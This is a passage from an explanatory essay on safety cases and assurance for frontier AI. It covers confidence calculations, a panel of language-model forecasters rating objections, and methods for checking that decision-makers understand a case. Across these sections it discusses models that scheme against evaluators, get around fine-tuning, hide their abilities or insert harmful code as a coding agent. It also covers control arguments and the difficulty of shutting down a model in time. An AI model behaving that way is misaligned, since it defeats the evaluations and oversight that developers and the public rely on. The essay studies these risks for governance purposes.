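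DNV also stands to gain if companies accept its advice. It predicts on its page about the practice, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, that better tools for assuring AI will almost certainly create opportunities for assurance services. It launched the 2026 paper in San Francisco at an event that included AI investors and entrepreneurs, according to its *Shaping the future of AI assurance*. This commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and DNV has long experience with dangerous equipment. But its public accounts of the two documents don't include a comparison showing that systems assured in this way have fewer accidents.

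### A trial on a cyber-misuse safety case

Barrett and colleagues, working in an AI governance programme run by Arcadia Impact, tried out Assurance 2.0 on part of a safety case for frontier AI. The main claim was that deploying a model would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They built on a published template that supports this claim with an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. Its two branches are that the model wouldn't give attackers significant help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

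The expanded second branch uses details made up for illustration, so the trial tested the method and not the safety of any real model. The branch includes the claim, also found in Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation, that the developer would take a dangerous model out of service within a week. The evidence for the last step, going offline within a day, is a successful rehearsal of the emergency procedure. A side claim is that the rehearsal represents real conditions, and a defeater is that the company might not follow the procedure under pressure. Even a precisely timed rehearsal would not show whether executives would accept the cost of shutting down a profitable product.

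Barrett and colleagues then calculated how confident assessors would have to be in each of the seven components of this small section, all of which were necessary. Assessors would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component to have 95 per cent confidence in the overall claim, whether the confidences were multiplied or the doubts added. A complete case would have many more components, so each would need even higher confidence.

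They think even 99.3 per cent would be very hard to achieve for components that depend on predictions. They point out that the requirement could ease if several diverse arguments supported the same claim, or if the claim included a probability. They consider it an open question whether any practical method can reach the confidence needed for the most serious harms.

To get probabilities for uncertain claims, one study tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, instructed to answer as economists, policy analysts and other specialists. The study first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were resolved after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human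 forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened.

The panel then estimated how likely various objections to the safety case were to hold. They included:

| Objection | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace the monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
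| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

Evaluators can use fine-tuning, which is further training, to bring out a model's hidden abilities. Barrett and colleagues expected more work on the safety case to deal with most of these objections, so the figures apply to an early draft.

When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, which they see as an advantage over human judgement. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and 50 copies of one model share the same training even when they are given different job titles. Good calibration on Metaculus questions also gives limited support, because those questions had clear answers that the researchers could check, whereas nobody has a record of how often AI models scheme against evaluators. The 19 per cent figure is best treated as a reason to investigate further.

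Some doubts can't be measured. Evaluators can't test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has invented, so the template relies on monitoring after deployment. Any chance that the monitoring would miss such an attack is a residual doubt, and assessors would have to estimate the harm from an attack they can't describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, though someone would have to show that it was sufficient.

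They also found no general threshold for how much evidence is enough. Aircraft makers can use a standard such as DO-178C to determine how much work is required, but frontier AI had no equivalent in 2025, so developers had to decide for themselves.

Barrett and colleagues still recommend methods like Assurance 2.0 as AI becomes more capable, because looking for weaknesses improves the safety case even when the numerical estimates aren't credible. They also call for common guidelines for assessing confidence. They support using outside challengers, citing an external review that found a missile defence system could launch a missile by accident. They suggest prioritising objections by how much each could damage the argument, how likely it is to hold and how much work it would take to resolve.

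An inability argument can also stop holding as models become more capable. Barrett and colleagues thought in 2025 that one might be adequate for the models of the time. For more capable models, they expected developers to need control arguments (that safeguards would prevent a capable model from doing harm) or trustworthiness arguments (that the model wouldn't misuse its abilities). Both rely on claims that are harder to support. Evaluators can support an inability claim with evidence that a model can't do something even when they try hard to make it, but a trustworthiness claim requires evidence about what the model would do when nobody is testing it.

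### Does the person deciding understand the case?

A sound safety case is little use if the person who acts on it doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and four others argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. Now a team can use AI to produce a coherent document that nobody involved fully understands, and the pressure to release models quickly leaves less time to notice.

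They want the people responsible to record their understanding of the decision, how they framed it, the system in its surroundings, and the reasons for thinking it safe. A document called an Understanding Basis then explains why that understanding is good enough. It checks whether the argument is coherent, supported by evidence, and consistent with outside sources. It also lists "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that aren't strictly true but are true enough for the purpose. An example would be treating every pressure surge at the plant as one of five standard types.

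The decision-maker also writes a Personal Understanding Statement. For each subject, she must show that she can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise her view when the evidence changes. She also records what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. For the shutdown system, this might mean asking the manager what she would expect if two sensors froze at once, rather than having her sign a statement that she had read the report.

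The first test case concerns RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people. It wants an AI coding agent to write software for its products, but the agent might scheme and insert something harmful. The team started from Google DeepMind's safety case for scheming and analysed the decision from the viewpoints of the people involved. As a result, they dropped a justification for human oversight of the code, which RobotCorp's argument had taken from the earlier case, and examined whether RobotCorp could withdraw the agent in time. One problem was that stopping the agent wouldn't remove its code from robots already sold.

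The example also shows that a company can depend on knowledge it doesn't have. RobotCorp would benefit from including a safety case for the AI model in its own safety case, but the team writes that frontier developers don't currently make such cases available to customers.

The team's second test used the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of AI that far surpasses human abilities. This argument involves far more uncertainty and higher stakes than the first. Nobody can measure a system that doesn't exist, so most of the support has to come from theory and arguments about how such systems would work. The team could still set out the simplifications and ask what connected the argument to evidence. They add that recognising our inability to understand a highly advanced AI may itself be useful, since it could be a reason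 not to build one.

The team concludes that the method works in both cases, meaning that people can write down their understanding and devise tests of it. The team hasn't yet given those tests to real decision-makers. Its members also developed and tried the method themselves, with no comparison group using an ordinary safety case. The RobotCorp example makes it plausible that the method helps people find weak assumptions, but it doesn't show that executives would make better decisions. In a simple experiment, researchers could give two groups of managers the same flawed safety case, ask one group to complete a Personal Understanding Statement, and count how many in each group find the flaw.

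### Adapting old methods and admitting their limits

Others, like DNV, want to build on existing methods. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) proposes a safety argument for AI that covers the whole system and not just the model. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, considers how regulation could safely allow AI in nuclear operations and how to deal with the uncertainty AI brings.

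There is a good case for applying established safety assurance methods to AI. A test log needs a side claim that the tests reflect real conditions, whether the software is learned or written by hand, and a reviewer with a financial interest is a problem in any industry. AI developers who started from scratch would probably repeat mistakes that safety engineers have already made.

Developers can borrow the safety case from other industries, but borrowing it doesn't give them the knowledge that made it convincing there. Bloomfield and Rushby explain confidence in airliners partly by what manufacturers and regulators know before the final tests begin. Developers of a new general-purpose model have neither a complete specification nor decades of experience with similar designs, so even a carefully written safety case can leave its main claim uncertain.

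The same caution applies to developers' own statements of risk. Anthropic, for example, rates its models on a scale of AI Safety Levels. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues placed the models of the time at the second level, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities that were not yet useful in practice. Confidence in such a rating depends on which tests support it, whether anyone outside the company repeated them, and whether a model that was hiding its abilities would have produced the same results. If such a model would have, the knowledge behind the rating is weak even if the tests were thorough. The rating also applies only to the model the developer tested, not to its successor.

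When the stakes are extreme, the confidence needed far exceeds the confidence available. If a decision requires 99.99 per cent confidence and rests on seven necessary components, the total doubt can't exceed 0.01 per cent, or about 0.0014 per cent per component if shared equally. It is hard to imagine evidence that could justify so little doubt about whether executives will shut down a profitable model within a day.

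Limiting the harm a system can do lowers the confidence needed in it, as with running the reactor at low pressure. The plant could fit the forklift with a bumper switch that cuts the power on contact, and run it slowly enough that a collision wouldn't seriously injure anyone. A manager could then accept considerable doubt about the camera. An AI developer can similarly restrict who uses a model and what it can control, provided that the restrictions don't depend on the model's good behaviour. These restrictions are much less useful if harm could spread before anyone notices it, or if someone has copied the model's weights. If the harm could be catastrophic and the developer can't limit it, weak knowledge of the model is a reason to keep it out of service, even if it has passed every test.
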